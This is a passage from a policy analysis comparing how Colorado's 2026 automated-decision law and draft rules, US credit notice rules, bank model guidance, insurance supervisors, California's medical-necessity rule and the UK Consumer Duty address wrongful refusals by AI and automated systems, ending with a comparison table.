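The new law requires a description of the decision but, unlike the 2024 law, does not mention the reasons for it. The attorney general must fill in such details by regulation before 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the operator to state the principal reasons specifically. "Your income is above the program limit of $75,000" would meet this requirement, but a reference to internal policies would not. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, so some of the August provisions may have changed.

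The law's definition of "meaningful human review" includes some of what review needs to work as a control. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The law does not require that reviewers have enough time, that they be able to disagree without harming their careers, or that the review come before the decision takes effect.

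The August draft would fill some of those gaps. It would protect reviewers from retaliation and from steering by senior managers. Operators would have to record when each review began and ended, which would reveal an average review time of 1.2 seconds. They would also have to finish the review within 45 days and suspend the adverse outcome during it "where possible". Without a suspension, a person could wait 75 days (30 for the notice and 45 for the review), while a household with six weeks of savings would run out of money after 42 days.

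Suspension helps someone who already receives a payment. It does nothing for a first-time applicant, because suspending a refusal does not provide a loan.

The August draft also makes reversibility a factor in whether a review is commercially reasonable. If the person faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable. The operator can rebut this by showing that the review is impossible or could not change the outcome. The test therefore includes the affected person's losses, which a register based only on the operator's losses would leave out.

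The August draft also gives a weaker example, in which a shopper applies for a store credit card and the software refuses her because her credit score is too low. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the score was below the threshold, and the draft says no further review is necessary. That procedure would have upheld every refusal caused by Equifax's scoring error, because the lenders' software was working properly but had received wrong scores. The borrowers' right to correct data would not have helped either, since the law excludes scores from that right.

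### The argument over Colorado's change

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the case for the new law, saying that it moves attention from the technology to its outcomes. A refused borrower can use a notice and a right to correct her file, whereas an impact assessment can go unused. The 2024 law already included rights like these, so the new law mainly removed duties about the system. Those duties concerned discrimination and might not have revealed a fault that harmed every group equally, such as the misread wages.

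The strongest argument against the change is that the rights it leaves in place help only people who use them. Suppose an operator wrongly refuses 40 people a day and 18% of them ask for a review, the rate at which patients appealed refusals of nursing-facility care. Even if reviewers corrected every refusal they reviewed, that would fix about seven a day and leave 33 in place. The operator would not have to look for the 33 or check whether the seven had a common cause. The 2024 law at least required an annual review of each system, though only for discrimination.

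Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 must generally first give the operator 60 days to fix the violation if it can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, enforcement will depend on complaints, and silent failures produce few of them.

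The US Chamber of Commerce objects to a presumption in the October draft of the rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If a decision-maker has reviewed the software's output about a person and the decision agrees with it, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate software.

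The objection has some force. If a reviewer and a program each get 95% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their errors are independent, they will agree about 90% of the time without either influencing the other (0.95² + 0.05²). But an outsider would also see high agreement if the reviewer simply approved all the program's decisions. Unlike the affected person, the operator can tell which is happening, so it is reasonable to make the operator produce the evidence. The October draft lets it rebut the presumption by showing independent review of substantial information, for example with decisions that reviewers recorded before seeing the program's.

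Crenshaw also wants the state to confirm that the law does not cover tools that apply fixed cutoffs set by people, because these tools exercise no discretion. This exclusion would remove one of the law's advantages over the EU's, since fixed rules caused the harm in both Robodebt and MiDAS.

Consumer groups, by contrast, say the proposed rules are too weak. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, calls them a positive step but told the public hearing on 26 October that many of them would let operators keep avoiding responsibility. Companies at the same hearing asked for more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which are unlikely to include silent failures because the operator doesn't know about them.

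The start date was still 1 January as of 20 November, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, but with very different thresholds for which systems they cover.

### Refusal notices for credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing internal standards or saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. These requirements apply whether a loan officer, a statistical model or an agent made the decision.

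If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it relied on. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

These notices work well for errors that the applicant can recognise. If a notice says that her debts are too high, she can obtain the report and find another person's loan in it. The notices are little help with an error like Equifax's, because the applicant cannot tell a wrong score from a correct one.

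An applicant also cannot tell from a notice whether the reason was a good one. A lender could send 10,000 accurate notices without knowing how many of those applicants would have repaid, and Regulation B does not require it to find out.

### Model guidance for banks

The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on banks' models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and have enough standing to force changes. It also tells banks to consider risks that models share because they rely on common data or assumptions, and to validate models they buy from vendors.

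However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A bank may also use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, but the guidance then calls for closer attention to the model and possibly limits on its use.

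The guidance advises closer oversight of models that matter more to the bank, and suggests portfolio size as one measure of this. But a portfolio contains only the loans a bank has made, so its size doesn't reflect how many people the model wrongly refused. LendingClub turned down 86% of its applicants in 2012, and none of them would count towards the size of its portfolio.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks have to choose suitable controls under their general risk management, which, according to American Banker, leaves them on their own to sort out many of their concerns about agents. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on these systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), but a request for information would not itself create any duty.

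If a lender replaces a statistical score with an agent, the guidance might therefore no longer cover its software, but the lender would still have the same duty to give reasons for a refusal.

### Insurance supervisors and California's doctors

American states regulate most private insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half of the states have since issued in some form. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, covering testing, model drift and suppliers, and to expect questions about it during examinations. The bulletin creates few new rules and mainly states that existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling apply to decisions that AI makes or supports.

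The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that 12 states began piloting in 2026. Examiners can use it to find out how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs its AI systems, which ones carry high risk and what data they rely on. This could help supervisors find systems they did not know about. But an insurer's description of its governance does not show how many claims it wrongly refused. To estimate that, an examiner would still have to re-decide a sample of refused claims.

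California has gone further for medical care. Since January 2025, state law has barred health insurers' AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An AI tool used in the process may not base its determination solely on group data.

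nH Predict's comparisons with other patients might not meet that last condition, but federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

The California rule also requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically, and to open the tools to state inspection. An inspector could demand a random sample of refusals, but the rule does not require one. It also sets no minimum time for a doctor to spend on a case. A doctor could sign every refusal after only seconds of review, so an inspector would need time records as well as signatures.

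American health insurers also have to publish some of their denial and overturn rates, but these rates do not show how many unappealed denials were wrong.

### Customer outcomes in Britain

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, above all the Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023. The duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes those customers get. A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must take appropriate action, which can include paying redress.

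The duty applies whatever technology the firm uses, so it covers both a fixed rule and an agent. It also links monitoring to putting harm right, a link the EU and Colorado laws largely leave out. But it does not specify how firms should measure outcomes, so a lender could monitor its borrowers and look much less closely at the applicants it rejected. It also requires firms to put harm right only once they have identified it, and sets no deadline for identifying it.

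SS1/23, a 2023 statement on model risk, covers fixed rules better than SR 26-2 does. In it, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, asks them to consider applying their model controls to complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if those rules are not models. A bank that did this could examine the kind of code that the American guidance excludes. The statement is still mainly about risks to the bank.

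Neither British regime covers the agencies that pay benefits. Parliament learned of HMRC's errors with Child Benefit partly through the National Audit Office, which examined the scheme after the payments had stopped.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the world's largest economies. It has been studying how banks and insurers use AI, and in 2026 it held the consultation that AIUC responded to.

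The Board cannot impose rules on banks, but national supervisors often turn its recommendations into rules of their own. Its task is to protect the financial system, so it has most reason to worry about faults that many institutions share. A shared fault in lending software could concern the Board if it caused lenders to make too many bad loans or suddenly stop lending. A vendor's error that caused 50 lenders to wrongly refuse a few thousand borrowers in total could seriously harm those borrowers, but it would be too small to threaten the system.

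### The four kinds of evidence

Random audits of refused unemployment claims in American states come closest to providing the evidence on wrong refusals, and they predate all of these AI rules. The table compares the regimes that apply to AI systems in credit, insurance and benefits as of late 2026.

| Regime | Every refusal passes through the control | How many refusals are wrong | How fast the operator finds a fault | Whether it can restore people |
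|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Partly: logs and trained overseers | Partly: accuracy figures and performance data | Monitoring, but no limit on the delay | No: the duty is to correct the system |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | No | No: only reviews that people request | No | Partly: reconsideration on request |
| US credit refusal notices | No | No: reasons for each refusal only | No | No |
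| US bank model guidance (SR 26-2), not enforceable | No | Partly: outcomes of the loans a bank made | Monitoring, with no deadline | No |
| NAIC bulletin and evaluation tool | Partly: governance and lists of systems | Partly: testing, with no set sample of refusals | Checks for drift, with no deadline | No |
| California's medical-necessity rule | Partly: a clinician must make each refusal | Partly: periodic review, with no set method | No | No |
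| UK Consumer Duty | No | Partly: monitoring of customers' outcomes | Monitoring, with no deadline | Partly: redress where appropriate, but no rehearsal |
| Financial Stability Board | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty |
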